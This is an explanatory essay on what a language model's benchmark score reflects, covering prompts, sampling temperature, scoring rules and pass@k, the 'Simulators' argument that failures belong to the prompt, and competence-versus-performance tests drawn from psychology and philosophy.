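# What a test score says about a generative model: its training or the configuration it was given

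## How a language model produces an answer to a test question

A large language model is a program that takes a piece of text and computes the probability of each fragment that could come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Developers, companies and governments judge the models largely by benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a set way of marking the results, usually quoted as percentages. The score depends partly on the model's weights, the numbers that training sets and that stay fixed during the test. It also depends on the configuration, which is everything the tester sets at test time, from the wording of the question to the rule for marking the answer.

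People tend to credit or blame the model alone for a test score. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, observes that researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were capabilities, so a good score on mathematics problems is reported as an ability to reason mathematically. Whether that inference is sound depends on what happens between asking the question and scoring the answer.

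### From the prompt to the mark

A multiple-choice exam might include the question "Which gas makes up most of Earth's atmosphere?" with the options (A) oxygen, (B) carbon dioxide, (C) nitrogen and (D) argon. The right answer is C.

The tester first writes a prompt, the text that the model has to continue or answer. It contains the question, usually the four options, perhaps an instruction, and often a last line such as "Answer:". A small program then splits the prompt into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The developer chose that vocabulary before training and the tester cannot change it, but the tester's wording determines which tokens the model receives. A stray space at the end of the prompt can produce a split that was rare in the training data. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, who develop a popular program for running benchmarks,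 move such spaces out of the prompt for this reason (*Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, 2024).

Next, the weights turn the tokens into one number for every entry in the vocabulary, and a standard formula converts these numbers into probabilities that add up to one. Training has fixed the whole calculation and the prompt is its only input, so the tester chooses nothing at this step.

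The software must now pick a token, and the tester can again influence the choice, this time through a setting called temperature. The software divides the model's raw numbers by the temperature before converting them into probabilities, so a low temperature favours the most likely tokens and a high one evens out the probabilities. Suppose that the right answer is C and that, after some version of the prompt, the probabilities are 50% for A, 30% for C and 10% each for B and D. At temperature 1 the software draws a token with these probabilities, so it picks the right answer in three runs out of ten on average. At 0.5 the probabilities become about 69% for A and 25% for C. At 0 the software always takes the most likely token, A, so the right answer never appears. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance that nine countries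 and the European Union drew up for outside evaluators, says that even at 0 the output can vary a little from run to run, for instance because of how a provider groups requests on its machines.

The software appends the chosen token to the text and feeds the longer text back into the model. This repeats until the model produces an end token or the text reaches a length limit set by the tester or provider. If the prompt asks for reasoning before the answer letter, each sentence of reasoning becomes input for what follows, so an early mistake or a useful intermediate step changes the probabilities of the final letter.

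The scorer comes last, and the tester has full control over how it works. One common method searches the generated text for a pattern such as "Answer: C". A reply that names nitrogen but omits the letter counts as wrong. Biderman and colleagues point out that without the extraction code and the raw outputs, an outsider can hardly tell whether the model used the wrong format or didn't know the answer. *QVAC Genesis III* (2026), which describes a collection of training text for science and mathematics, uses a second language model to identify which option the generated text gives as its final answer. This second model can also return "no answer" or "multiple answers", which separates unclear replies from wrong ones.

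The other common method generates no text. The scorer attaches each option to the prompt in turn, multiplies the probabilities of the option's tokens (in practice it adds their logarithms) and takes the option with the highest result as the model's answer. This puts long options at a disadvantage, because each extra token multiplies the result by another number below one, so many testers average over the length. Averaging can change which option is chosen. Suppose "nitrogen" is a single token with probability 0.30, while "carbon dioxide" is two tokens with probabilities 0.15 and 0.90. The product is higher for nitrogen (0.30 against 0.135), but the average per token (the geometric mean) is higher for carbon dioxide (about 0.37 against 0.30). The choice of rule therefore determines whether the model is marked right, even though the weights, the prompt and the probabilities are the same.

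Testers cannot always use the same method for every model, because some companies do not disclose token probabilities. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a multiple-choice test of advanced mathematics, therefore ranks options by length-adjusted probability for models with public weights and uses generated text for closed models. A difference in scores between the two groups could come from the models or from the scoring method.

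### Base models and post-training

Developers first train a model only to predict the next token in a very large body of text. The resulting base model continues text, so whether it answers a question depends on whether an answer is the likely continuation.

A base model's answer to the atmosphere question can depend on the heading above it. Under "Final exam, with answer key", the likely continuation is "C", which the scorer marks right. If the heading is instead "Mistakes our pupils often make", and the question, options and last line stay the same, a likely continuation is "A. Many pupils pick oxygen because it is the gas we breathe." The scorer marks this wrong, although it is an excellent prediction of what such a page would contain. The weights are the same in both cases, and the explanation in the second continuation would make little sense from a writer who did not know that oxygen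 is the wrong answer.

The example is invented, but Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, found deliberately incorrect reasoning in a public training corpus, including a passage that demonstrates a common mistake in applying supply and demand. Good textbooks include such passages on purpose, so cleaner training data would not remove them. Chan and colleagues conclude that a base model's output cannot count as a genuine attempt at the right answer, and that findings about reasoning errors in base models do not necessarily apply to the assistants people use.

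Biderman and colleagues are more hopeful about testing base models. They argue that ranking the options by probability can give a useful measure even of a model that cannot write a usable answer. This is reasonable, since the method removes failures of format, but it does not remove the problem of the heading. Under "Mistakes our pupils often make", the option with the highest probability may well be oxygen too.

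Post-training is the further training that turns a base model into an assistant or a reasoning model. It usually begins with pairs of an instruction and a good response, in a fixed template with special markers for the user's and the assistant's parts. The model still learns to predict tokens, but only those in the response count. Developers then commonly show the model a preferred and a rejected response to the same instruction and adjust the weights to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other. Many also use reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely, such as a mathematical answer that a program has checked. After post-training, the marker that opens the assistant's part nearly always precedes a serious attempt at the task, which is why Chan and colleagues accept correctness as a fair standard for post-trained models but reject it for base models. Preference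 and correctness still differ somewhat as standards, since people do not always prefer the correct response.

Post-training changes the weights, so a base model and the assistant made from it count as different models in a test, even when they share a name. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of six open models before and after post-training, lists three lines of post-training that start from one base model, OLMo 3 7B: one for explicit reasoning, one for conversation, and one that used reinforcement learning without any example responses. The template with its markers, by contrast, is part of the prompt, and a tester can get it wrong.

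Testers steer base models mainly with examples. A zero-shot prompt contains only the question, perhaps with an instruction, while a few-shot prompt puts several solved questions before it. If five solved questions each end in a single correct letter, the prompt resembles an answer key, and the model becomes likely to end the sixth with a single correct letter too. The examples don't change the model's weights, so their effect ends when the tester removes them from the prompt.

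### Several attempts at one question

Because sampling involves chance, a tester can run the same question many times. The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each sample has a 20% chance of being right, five samples all fail with probability 0.8^5, or about 33%, so the chance of at least one success is about 67%. The general formula is 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the chance that a single sample is correct. It holds only if the samples are independent draws from the same prompt, and *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) says that some users of the measure ignore this condition.

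Pass@k for a whole benchmark is the average over its problems, so extra attempts raise it less when some problems are much harder for the model than others. A model that always solves one problem in five and never solves the rest scores 20% whether it gets one attempt per problem or five. Real models fall between this case and one where every problem has the same chance of being solved. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, tested Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing programs, on 164 programming problems. It solved 28.8% with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100. If every problem had had the same 28.8% chance, 100 samples would have solved practically all of them. The chances were very unequal, and for three of the problems the paper gives 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005 per sample. At 0.005, all 100 samples fail about six times in ten.

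The best temperature also depends on k, the number of samples. For one smaller version of Codex, it was 0.2 with one sample and 0.8 with 100, because variety helps when only one sample has to be correct.

Pass@k also assumes that something can recognise the correct sample. For programs, automatic tests can do this. Chen and colleagues drew 100 samples per problem from an improved Codex. Selecting the sample to which the model gave the highest average probability per token solved 44.5% of the problems, while selecting with the tests solved 77.5%. On multiple-choice questions, pass@k is nearly uninformative, because blind guessing among four options succeeds at least once in five tries about 76% of the time.

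### What a configuration contains

The choices described so far make up most of the list. The table follows the International Network's guidance, with the role and the tools added.

| Part of the configuration | What the tester decides |
|---|---|
| Prompt | Wording, layout of the options, the answer format it asks for |
| Examples | How many solved questions come first, and which |
| Role | Any standing instruction about who or what is answering |
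| Sampling settings | Temperature, and any cut-off for improbable tokens |
| Tools and harness | What the model can use, and the software around it that assembles prompts, keeps its memory and runs the tools |
| Compute budget | How much reasoning to allow, the maximum length, the number of attempts |
| Provider | Which company's machines run the model, and with what numerical precision |
| Safeguards | Whether filters and refusals stay on |
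| Scoring rule | How to find the answer, how to mark it, and how to combine several attempts |

Published tests differ on nearly all of these settings. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* compares four public programs that run GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult four-option science questions. The default temperature is 0 in one program, 0.5 in two and 1 in the fourth. Two of the four prompt the model to think step by step.

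The effect of such differences varies with the model. Biderman and colleagues tested several base models from 2022 and 2023 on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, using two methods. In the first, the prompt held only the question and the scorer compared the full answers. In the second, the prompt also listed the options and the scorer compared their letters. Mistral-7B scored 50.1% with the first method and 72.4% with the second, while GPT-NeoX-20B fell from 38.0% to 26.6%, barely above guessing. Because the prompt and the scored strings changed together, the comparison cannot separate their effects. Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature for gpt-oss, a more recent reasoning model from OpenAI, and its scores on GPQA Diamond ranged only from 74% to 80%. The test has so few questions that chance could explain that spread. For simple question-and-answer tests, the wording seems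 to matter less than it did, at least for reasoning models.

Other settings can still spoil a result without anyone noticing. In Epoch AI's runs, one provider never received the instruction about how much reasoning gpt-oss should do, so the model scored the same at all three reasoning levels.

Readers of a published score often cannot check which settings produced it. Anthropic claimed 65% on GPQA Diamond for a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, but Epoch AI measured 55% over 16 runs. Epoch AI attributes the gap to evaluation settings but cannot say which ones, because those who publish scores often leave out the prompt and the temperature. Settings also change from one release to the next. The forum post *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* reports that Anthropic's score for Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, was an average of 25 trials with reasoning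 on, while the score for Opus 4.5 came from five trials, apparently without reasoning. Part of any gain between the two may therefore come from the settings. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 notice from the American standards institute NIST, describes consistent practices in this field as "only beginning to emerge".

Suppose a model answers "A. Oxygen" and the scorer marks it wrong. This result shows that these weights, in this configuration, produced a wrong answer on this run. Showing that they usually do so in this configuration takes repeated runs. The claim that the model cannot answer the question extends to configurations nobody has tried, and the claim that it does not know what air consists of is about the weights themselves. A right answer is also hard to interpret, because a blind guess among four options is right a quarter of the time.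 The question is which of these claims one score supports, and what further evidence the others need.

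## The argument that test performance belongs to the configuration

In September 2022 the writer known as janus published "Simulators", an essay about what kind of thing a language model is. The blog Astral Codex Ten dates it to just before ChatGPT appeared, and its evidence came mostly from GPT-3, the base model OpenAI announced in 2020. In one passage, janus argues that people commonly blame the wrong thing when a model fails a test.

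### The parable of the two tests

The argument starts from a school exam and reaches the model in six steps.

1. A student fails an exam. The laws of physics governed everything the student did, yet nobody concludes that the laws of physics have not mastered the course.
2. The conclusion would be absurd, because another student, governed by the same laws, passes the same exam.
3. The exam therefore measures a property of the student, who is one particular arrangement of matter.
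4. A model's weights resemble physical laws in one respect. They apply the same calculation to any text, and repeated sampling carries that text forward token by token.
5. Different opening texts lead to better or worse attempts at the same question. A tester can try only one at a time, and there are far too many to search.
6. A failure therefore shows that one text, carried forward by these weights, went wrong. It does not show what the weights would produce from another text, and the tester has probably not found the best one.

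The essay calls the trained model a simulator. A simulacrum is anything that takes shape in the generated text, such as a character, an author or a conversation. The essay also draws a comparison with Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule. Some patterns of cells, called gliders, move across the grid, but the rule does not move. According to janus, the sentence "GPT got the question wrong" confuses the rule with the pattern. When a base model continues a page headed "Mistakes our pupils often make" and picks oxygen as the main gas in the air, the simulacrum is the pupil who believes this.

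Bad answers reveal little about a model's ability because, the essay claims, a model trained to predict text can simulate characters of any skill level up to a limit set by its own power. A strong model must be able to produce a beginner's chess blunders to predict beginners' games well, though a weak model cannot keep up a master's play.

The comparison with physics has a weakness. A student's knowledge of the course is stored in the brain, which is part of the arrangement of matter, while a language model's knowledge is stored largely in its weights, which correspond to the laws of physics. The question about the atmosphere contains a few dozen words, and "nitrogen" appears only as one of four options, so whatever makes it more likely than oxygen must come from the weights. A tester can also compare two models by giving them the same prompt, but nobody can sit an exam under different laws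 of physics.

The essay itself warns that the verdict "knowledge is purely a property of configurations" does not simply carry over to GPT, and claims only that the parable of the two tests does. In a later reply to a reader, janus explained the difference with an imaginary machine that takes a picture and opens a window onto a parallel world starting from that picture. If the people behind the window behave stupidly, the natural response is to try another picture, because their stupidity is in their brains. A prompt is much too coarse to describe a brain, so the model has to supply most of the thinking that a character appears to do. A stupid character may therefore be the product of a weak model.

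This leaves three explanations for a wrong answer, which can look the same in each case. The weights may be too weak to work out what a competent character would write. The prompt may call for an incompetent character. Or the prompt may work badly with this model. For instance, an unusual style may fail to bring up the relevant knowledge, or the prompt may ask for the answer before the reasoning, so that the reasoning only justifies a guess.

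A thought experiment can show that a model may fail a question without lacking the knowledge, since one coherent counterexample is enough. It cannot show how often this happens, so it cannot settle whether test scores mainly reflect training or configuration. If rewording changed only one answer in a thousand, testers could still treat failure as a sign of missing knowledge, even though the inference is logically invalid. janus based the claim that prompts matter a great deal on experiments with GPT-3 and long personal experience, and was almost certain of finding a better prompt for any task within fifteen minutes, and a still better one within an hour. That claim is about one model from 2020, and only measurements can support it.

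### Benchmarks inherited from supervised learning

The essay also objects to the tests themselves. In supervised learning, developers train a program on questions paired with correct answers, then test it on questions it has not seen. The training rewards only correct answers, so a wrong answer is fair evidence that the program did not learn the task. Researchers used question sets of this kind to test GPT-3, whose training had rewarded realistic continuations whether or not they were correct.

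OpenAI dealt with the problem mainly through few-shot prompts. According to the essay, this can work but comes with no guarantee, because some other prompt may produce much better answers from the same weights.

Question-and-answer tests also rest on the assumption that a task ends with one answer. But a language model can write out intermediate steps or ask itself an easier question first, and a test that scores only an immediate answer doesn't measure this ability. This criticism has become somewhat weaker since 2022, because developers now train reasoning models to write out their working before they answer, and many tests allow it.

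Part of this critique comes from the blogger nostalgebraist, whom janus quotes. In *larger language models may disappoint you*, nostalgebraist (2021) explains that an experimenter who wants to know whether a mouse can solve a maze puts food at the end. The mouse wants the food, so if it never gets there, it probably can't. A prompt gives a base model no comparable incentive. Much of the model's training consisted of working out what mistakes a given writer would make and then making them, so nostalgebraist concludes that prompting tends to vastly underestimate what a model can do in principle. Nostalgebraist calls a test that does provide such an incentive an "ecological evaluation". Such tests are lacking, but a footnote in "Simulators" names one possible exception, which is measuring how well a model predicts text it has not seen. That test measures exactly what training rewarded, but its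 results are hard to translate into abilities.

The draft also discusses what a score of 50% on a mathematics test means. A human who gets half the answers wrong has usually either not learned some of the techniques or become tired. According to nostalgebraist, language models fail in other ways. They miss questions at random even though they can solve all of them. They solve an equation when the question says "find X" and fail when it says "solve for X". They also write as a student whose ability the text has not yet established, so after one chance mistake, repeating it is the consistent way to continue. Inferring a level of understanding from a score, as people usually do, assumes that the test-taker fails in the ways humans do.

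One way to reveal a skill the model may already have is to train it further on the task, or to leave its weights unchanged and train a small additional component that reads its internal state. But this training may teach the skill instead of revealing it. The draft plays down this worry because adjusting only the bias terms, a small subset of the weights, seemed to work about as well as adjusting all of them. That result makes it more likely that the training mostly strengthens existing patterns, but it doesn't rule out new learning.

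The draft next compares GPT-3 with BERT-Large, an older model 500 times smaller that had received further training on each task. On most tasks, GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt scored about as well as BERT-Large. Either GPT-3 was far more capable than its prompted scores suggested, or the extra size had added very little. The draft first said that nobody knew which, but its author withdrew this after reading about a method that optimises the model's input by training instead of having a person write it. With that method, GPT models matched BERT models of similar size.

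Prompted tests can also overstate a model's ability, or at least how much models have improved. A larger model is better at guessing which task the tester has in mind, so it scores higher even if it is no better at the task itself. nostalgebraist thinks people routinely mistake such gains for gains in ability. Searching for a good prompt adds another distortion, because the score then partly reflects the human tester's knowledge of language and the task.

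### Why successes and failures count differently

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer who experimented with GPT-3 in June 2020, argued that sampling can prove that a model has some knowledge but not that it lacks it. As Branwen put it, "The question is not whether a given prompt works, but whether any prompt works." Branwen compares this to testing a child's intelligence. It is hard to get a top score by accident but easy to fail on purpose, so the score of a frightened or hostile child doesn't measure the child's intelligence.

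In one user's session, GPT-3 answered the same question incorrectly as one character and correctly as another. The prompt introduced the physicist Stephen Hawking as a very smart man who answers clearly and correctly. When asked how many cookies there are on three plates with one cookie each, the simulated Hawking said eight. The model then also wrote the questioner's next line, which politely corrected the answer to three. A tester who stopped at Hawking's answer would have recorded a failure and missed the correct answer that followed. With such small numbers, the correct answer could also have been luck.

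Sampling settings can also hide a right answer. *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?*, a forum discussion, describes cases in which GPT-3 gives the same wrong answer every time at temperature 0, although sampling at temperature 1 and then ranking the results would almost always find the right one. Ranking means generating several complete answers and keeping the one with the highest overall probability. It can find answers that temperature 0 misses because the most likely first token doesn't always begin the most likely answer. Suppose a wrong first token has a probability of 60% but can continue in two equally likely ways, while the right one has a probability of 40% and only one continuation. Each complete wrong answer then has a probability of 30%, and the right one has 40%. At temperature 0, the software picks the 60% token and never reaches the right answer.

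All this supports caution about failures, but Branwen's rule on its own goes too far. If every success counts for the model and every failure counts against the prompt, no result could refute the claim that a model can do something. In practice, Branwen was stricter than his rule. He considered that language models might be unable to do the task only after ruling out a bad prompt, too little room for text, tokenization that hid the relevant letters, and unlucky sampling.

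He also reports a negative result that is hard to attribute to random sampling. In a parity task, which asks whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones, he looked at the probabilities that GPT-3 gave to the answers 0 and 1. They stayed almost exactly 50:50 however many solved examples he added. If the model had learned even part of the rule from the examples, the probabilities should have shifted. This doesn't cover every possible prompt, but it is much better evidence that the model lacks the ability than a few wrong answers would be.

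One reader of "Simulators" went further. Disappointing sessions with GPT-3 had lowered their opinion of the model, but the essay persuaded them to withdraw that judgement entirely. They reasoned that a strong model would simulate weak characters just as readily as a weak model would. Suppose a strong model answers an open question correctly in 90% of its serious attempts and a weak model in 30%, and that anything other than a serious attempt is wrong. Whether the reader was right then depends on how often the prompt leads to a serious attempt, because that determines how well one result distinguishes the strong model from the weak one.

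| | Serious attempt in 10% of runs | Serious attempt in 90% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Strong model fails | 91% | 19% |
| Weak model fails | 97% | 73% |
| One failure favours "weak" by a factor of | 1.07 | 3.8 |
| One success favours "strong" by a factor of | 3 | 3 |

A single failure is strong evidence about the model with the good prompt but almost no evidence with the poor one, so the reader was nearly right about the poor prompt. A success favours the strong model by the same factor in both cases, which is the sound part of Branwen's asymmetry. But the asymmetry is a matter of degree, and failures accumulate. Fifty failures with fifty independent prompts, all as poor as the first, would favour the weak model by a factor of about 24. Failures with fifty variants of one prompt would not accumulate in this way if the variants shared a flaw.

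A success is also weaker evidence when luck can produce it. If the question has four options and every run without a serious attempt is a blind guess, one success with the poor prompt raises the odds that the model is the strong one by a factor of only about 1.2. The blogger nostalgebraist doubts that successes show stable abilities at all, having read tens of thousands of generated texts and seen models both succeed and fail at practically everything. The draft describes only different failures and their probabilities. On this view, a success shows that a right answer is possible, which may be of little use to somebody who needs one every time.

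The phrase "any prompt" is also too broad. A prompt that says "Nitrogen makes up most of the air" will get "nitrogen" out of nearly any model, so some limit on prompts is necessary. One proposed limit came out of an argument about whether language models simulate anything.

### The dispute over the word "simulator"

Oliver Habryka, who leads the team behind the forum where the essay appeared, later reviewed it and called its core thesis wrong. He had seen many people draw confident and mistaken conclusions from it. His main objection, for which he refers to an argument by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, is that predicting a text is a different task from simulating its writer. The internet probably contains a list of products of two primes, each followed by its factors, such as 8,633, 89, 97. The writer could choose two primes and multiply them. A model that processes text from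 left to right gets the product first and has to factor it to predict what comes next. With large primes, this is much harder than anything the writer did, and simulating the writer would not help.

Habryka adds the example of an actor, who may study the period of the play and use his own knowledge to solve a problem before working out how the character would have solved it. Habryka thinks a language model, whose strengths and weaknesses differ greatly from a person's, is even less likely to predict human writing mainly by simulating human minds.

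Zack Davis, another forum member, replied that Habryka had missed the point. Davis agreed that language models are predictors and probably do not run a simulation internally, and he would accept a different word. He cared more that training on prediction copies abilities from data, and that the field's older categories do not describe the result. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom had sorted advanced AI into tools, oracles that answer questions, genies that carry out orders, and sovereigns that act on their own. A base model fits none of these categories, although a suitable prompt can make it behave like several of them. Habryka answered that many sentences in the essay make no sense unless "simulation" means stepping a process forward in time.

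Charlie Steiner replied to Habryka that the simulation happens in the sampling loop. In this view, the text so far is the state of a small world, and the weights provide the rule for its next step, however they work internally. Habryka objected that this would make nearly any system with feedback a simulator and asked what the label helps predict. Steiner conceded that the label is no more accurate than talking about next-token prediction, but defended it as a useful abbreviation.

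The parable of the two tests holds whichever side of this dispute is right, because its steps depend only on the loop. Habryka's objection does weaken the case for a habit the parable encourages, attributing wrong answers to an ignorant character. If the model does not work by simulating characters, a wrong answer may have another cause. In Yudkowsky's list, for example, the correct factors are the only realistic continuation after twenty correct factorisations, whoever wrote the list. The prompt therefore comes close to putting food in the maze, and a model that fails cannot have been playing a bad student.

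Steiner also restated the claim that only simulacra know things. Some texts lead a model to state a fact more easily than others, and there is no neutral way to ask. He compares GPT to a compression program that turns a short file into a long one. The less the short file has to contain, the more the program itself contributes. He writes that GPT "knows a fact well when that fact is the result of simple initial conditions." The weights have supplied the fact if a plain question is enough to produce "nitrogen", but much of the credit belongs to the prompt if the tester needs a page of hints.

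This adds a limit that Branwen's rule lacked. The more of the answer a prompt has to supply, the less a success counts, and repeated failures with simple prompts count against the model even if an elaborate prompt eventually works. The proposal is still informal because it needs a way to measure how simple a prompt is. Length is not enough, since a short prompt can give away an answer and a long one may contain only formatting.

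### Models trained to play one role

The essay describes models trained only to predict text, but most people now use assistants. Davis regards ChatGPT and Claude as simulacra too, characters that a predictor has learned to produce. How much of the argument applies to them depends on how post-training affects the range of characters the predictor can produce.

Steiner's comparison with AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing to win, suggests an answer. Given the first twenty moves of a game by the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, AlphaZero won't continue in Carlsen's style. Its training removes such variation by rewarding good moves in every position, whoever seems to be playing. A bad move therefore counts against AlphaZero itself. Reinforcement learning on correct answers has a similar but weaker effect on a language model.

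The question of how far it goes came up soon after the essay appeared. Developers usually combine the reward with a penalty for moving away from the original model's probabilities. In theory, the best outcome under such a penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to

original probability × exp(reward ÷ β),

where β is the weight of the penalty. In a reply to a reader, janus noted that with β = 1 this amounts to conditioning, the ordinary way of updating a probability on evidence. Post-training would then only select among the original model's continuations, much as a better prompt does, and the assistant would fit the theory without difficulty.

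The weights that developers used were much smaller, however. For Anthropic, janus cites 0.001, which amounts to counting the same evidence a thousand times. Suppose the original model gives the right answer a probability of 10%, and the reward favours it over the wrong one by three to one. Counting this evidence once raises the probability to 25%, and counting it ten times raises it to more than 99.9%. Real training stops long before it reaches the theoretical optimum, as janus also pointed out, so the formula does not describe any actual assistant. It does show that strong optimisation can make alternatives to the rewarded behaviour extremely rare. These include wrong answers that were good predictions, and also right answers if the reward favours a wrong one.

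This moves an assistant towards the right-hand column of the table. When nearly every run contains a serious attempt, a failure is much stronger evidence about the weights, which fits the view of Chan and colleagues that correctness is a fair standard for assistants. Imitating a poor student is therefore a much weaker excuse for a current assistant than it was for GPT-3. But a refusal is still weak evidence about what the model knows, and an assistant can still misunderstand the question or lack the tools or time the task needs.

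The theory's supporters still disagree about what an assistant is. In a forum exchange after the release of Claude 4 in 2025, one side argued that simulators and agents should differ measurably, since a simulator typically produces many characters with independent goals and an agent has a single coherent goal, but admitted that the two are often hard to tell apart. The other side thought that the model was probably still a simulator, but that after so much reinforcement learning it might be hard to distinguish an agentic model from an agentic character.

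A tester can use the parable without settling this question, because the tester only needs to know how much the score changes with the prompt. In Epoch AI's runs of gpt-oss, changes to the prompt and temperature moved the score by only a few points, so wrong answers in those runs depended much less on the choice of prompt than the parable might suggest. This may not hold for longer tasks, where the model depends on its tools and the software around it, or for a prompt that asks the assistant to be somebody else.

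## What it means to say that a model knows or can do something

Linguists and psychologists had to separate what people know from what they do in a test long before anyone tested language models. The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the usual terms in 1965. Competence is what a system knows or can do, and performance is what it does on a given occasion. Native English speakers know the past tense of "swim" but sometimes say "I swimmed yesterday". They also know the grammar of long nested sentences but get lost in them because their memory is limited. Other failures do show missing knowledge, as when people who speak only English cannot follow Mandarin.

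### Fair tests of competence

The psychologist Chaz Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, uses these examples to argue that people who compare humans with machines need to distinguish performance from competence, as developmental psychologists already do. Babies drop their toys as if they didn't know the toys would fall. But when researchers showed infants a puppet show in which an object floated without support, the infants stared at it longer than at an object resting on a surface. Apparently they knew that unsupported things fall, and dropped their toys because they had poor control of their hands.

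Removing an obstacle can also strengthen the evidence that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees may be unable to speak English only because they have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers raised a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky among people and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some signs and short phrases but never the syntax, which made it much more likely that he lacked the capacity for language.

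Firestone derives three ways of making a comparison fair, mostly from research on programs that classify images:

- Give the machine the human's limits. Tiny changes to a picture can make a program mistake a cat for a dog while people notice nothing. When researchers required the changes to work through a model of the human retina, the altered cats looked like dogs to people too, at least at a glance.
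- Give the human the machine's limits. Some programs label patterned noise "crossword puzzle", but they have to choose from a fixed list of labels. People who had to choose from such labels agreed with the programs more often than chance would predict.
- Give each the version of the task that suits it. Human recognition collapses when a fragment of a picture shrinks below a critical size, while the programs seemed to decline gradually. The experimenters had selected the fragments for people, however, and with fragments selected for the programs the same collapse appeared.

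One failure remained after all this. Nine image networks could learn to judge whether two shapes touch, but stayed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same. Poor perception of the shapes could not explain the failure, nor could a difference in the available answers, since humans and machines chose between the same two labels. The result covers only those networks and the training they received, but a claim that a model lacks a competence needs this kind of evidence.

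In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2026) define a language model's competence as the computational capacity to meet a task's standard of success under fair conditions, where nothing unrelated to the ability interferes and success is not luck. This definition does not refer to human-like knowledge. They call it "auxiliary oversight" when a tester overlooks the possibility that something other than a missing ability caused a failure.

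Their main example comes from Hu and Frank, who tested in two ways whether language models are sensitive to grammar. One method shows the model "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" and asks for the number of the better sentence. The other compares the probabilities the model gives to the two sentences, without asking it anything. The second method often gave better results. A model can reliably give "has" a higher probability than "have" and still be bad at judging the sentences explicitly and reporting its judgement as a number. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives a similar case from psychology, in which a base model cannot answer a test of false beliefs in the required format but may still show the relevant competence in the probabilities it gives to the alternative endings.

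Unequal preparation has the same effect. In one study, people beat language models at matching subjects with verbs across nested clauses. The people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had received only the test items. When Lampinen put a few examples in the models' prompts, the models did as well as the people or better.

What counts as unrelated to the ability is not always clear. One kind of puzzle says that ABC changes to ABE and asks what MNO changes to. Language models do well on such puzzles, but Lewis and Mitchell found that they do worse when the alphabet is rearranged, and concluded that the models lack a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied that the new version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which models do badly unless they can run code. Millière and Rathkopf consider this a plausible defence. But anyone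 who thinks that tracking positions is part of solving such an analogy will count the same failure against the model. The two sides need to agree on what the ability includes before they can use the score to settle the dispute.

Millière and Rathkopf also claim that researchers studying language models only infer missing competence from failure, never competence from success. That is hard to reconcile with Kearns's observation that researchers routinely report good scores as capabilities. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) consider mistakes in both directions. They treat a score as at best "defeasible evidence" of competence, meaning that further facts can overturn it. A model may succeed because the test items were in its training data, or fail because of an obstacle unrelated to the ability.

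The distinction between competence and performance also differs from the one between weights and configuration. Small networks trained on modular addition, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, can develop a correct general method while memorised answers still interfere with it. Millière and Rathkopf call such a network competent because researchers can isolate the part that adds correctly. But the method and the interference are both in the weights, so changing the prompt may not help. A user could reasonably say that the network cannot add, even though a researcher studying its circuits could reasonably disagree.

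### What it is for a model to try

"Fair conditions" is a vague phrase, and the philosophers Harding and Sharadin try to replace it with a definition in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* They treat the calculation performed by the weights as the model and everything else, including the sampling method and how text is split into tokens, as background conditions. They then consider the definition they think most people in the field use without stating it, which is that a model can do a task if it reliably succeeds under some set of background conditions.

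Their counterexample is the prompt "Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34?" The model prints 57, which is correct, but nobody would take this as evidence that it can add. Testing the prompt on other sums would reveal the problem, because the model would still print 57. But the definition doesn't limit how a tester turns questions into prompts, so a tester could work out each sum and put the answer in its prompt, such as "output 71" for 48 + 23. The model would then get every sum right.

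Harding and Sharadin therefore add a condition taken from an old philosophical analysis of human abilities, on which a person can do something if they would do it if they tried. For a model, "trying" means only that aiming at the task is the best explanation of the output. Their definition says that a model has a capability if, in some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever it tries in this sense. They suggest testing for it by changing the input in two ways:

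1. Make a change that matters to the task, such as replacing 23 with 24. The output should change.
2. Make a change that does not matter, such as asking for "the sum of 23 and 34". The output should stay the same.

The prompt that dictates 57 fails the first test, because the model still prints 57 after the numbers change. A prompt that asks for a random number between 50 and 60 fails the second, because even if the model prints 57, a small change in the wording is likely to produce another number. The tester discards outputs that fail either test and checks how often the rest are right.

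This separates two effects of a prompt that a score combines. According to Harding and Sharadin, solved examples get the model to attempt the task, while a request to reason step by step raises the chance that an attempt succeeds. The probability of an attempt and the probability that it succeeds determined how much a single failure could show about the strong and weak models above.

Harding and Sharadin discuss several of the test's problems. In a translation task, almost any change to the input matters, which leaves little to run the second test with. No behavioural test can distinguish two abilities that always lead to the same outputs, and they think researchers may sometimes have to examine the model's internal states to find out what it is doing.

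The rule about discarding outputs can also make an unstable model look more capable than it is. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. On 20 of them, its answer stays the same when the question is reworded, and 19 of those answers are right. On the other 80, its answer changes with the wording, so the tester discards them as failures to try and reports a success rate of 95%. But those answers may change because the model lacks the knowledge. Harding and Sharadin warn against relying on a small number of attempts, but they give no minimum.

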